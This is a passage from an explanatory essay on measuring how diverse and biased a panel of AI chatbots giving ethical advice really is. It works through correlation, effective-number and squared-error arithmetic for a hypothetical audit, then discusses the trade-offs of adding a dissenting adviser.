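| 2 | −2 | 0 | −13 | −25 | −10 |
| 3 | −14 | −12 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| 4 | −14 | −12 | −13 | −13 | −13 |
| 5 | −18 | −28 | −17 | −13 | −19 |
| 6 | −18 | −28 | −29 | −9 | −21 |
| 7 | −30 | −16 | −17 | −25 | −22 |
| 8 | −30 | −16 | −29 | +3 | −18 |
| **Lean** | **−16** | **−14** | **−15** | **−11** | **−14** |

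After subtracting each adviser's lean, the auditor finds a correlation of 0.64 between any two of the commercial chatbots and zero between D and each of them. The average over all six pairs is 0.32, so the effective number is

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.32) = 2.04

Without D, the other three chatbots would have been equivalent to only 1.32 independent advisers. If the errors of individual people on the same cases had a correlation of 0.2, four people would be equivalent to 2.5 independent advisers, and the panel would be somewhat less diverse than a group of people of the same size.

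The lean is a bigger problem. Each adviser's errors have a variance of 100 around its own lean, and the panel average has a variance of 49. The panel's average squared error is 14² + 49 = 245, and the lean accounts for 80% of it. D alone would do better, at 11² + 100 = 221. An auditor who reported only the effective number would make the panel look better than its best member.

The charity could add an adviser that leans toward duty, or tell users that the panel tends to understate duty by about 14 points. But that warning is correct only for people who accept the reference used to measure that gap.

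Eight cases illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real audit. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. With 200, the range would be about 0.55 to 0.72.

Ratings also don't show which considerations the advisers leave out. To find these gaps, the auditor could ask people which considerations matter in each case, then check which ones the advisers mention without prompting. If none of the four asks whether the daughter made her father a promise, for example, correlations won't show that omission. Jo and colleagues say a suitable baseline for free text is still unclear, so the auditor should report the gaps directly rather than calculate an effective number from them.

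### The price of difference

An unusual adviser may simply be worse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail others whose developers release the finished model but not the data. Suppose D's errors scattered three times as widely around the same lean and remained uncorrelated with the others'. The effective number would still be 2.04, because the formula assumes that all the advisers' errors are equally large. But the variance of the panel average would rise from 49 to 99, about the same as for one commercial chatbot. Without D, it would be 76. D's smaller lean would barely make up for the added variance, since the average squared error would be 295 with D and 301 without it.

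Some of this drop in performance depends on the test. An adviser trained on one religious community's writings might do badly on general questions and still serve that community well, much as Hodel and West's specialised models did better on their own subjects. A panel of such advisers would offer real variety, but users would need to know which subjects each adviser was reliable on.

Rewarding difference can also undermine agreement that people need. If the daughter asks whether she may secretly spend her father's savings, every adviser should tell her no. Training one of them to dissent would give her an excuse. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a single dissenter made people more likely to ignore good advice. Cohen and colleagues point out that predictors can agree on almost everything and still avoid joint failures if they err on different cases. To train for that, a developer has to know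 which answers are errors. In ethics, a developer can usually reward only disagreement in general, which will produce some arguments the other advisers missed and some bad ones.
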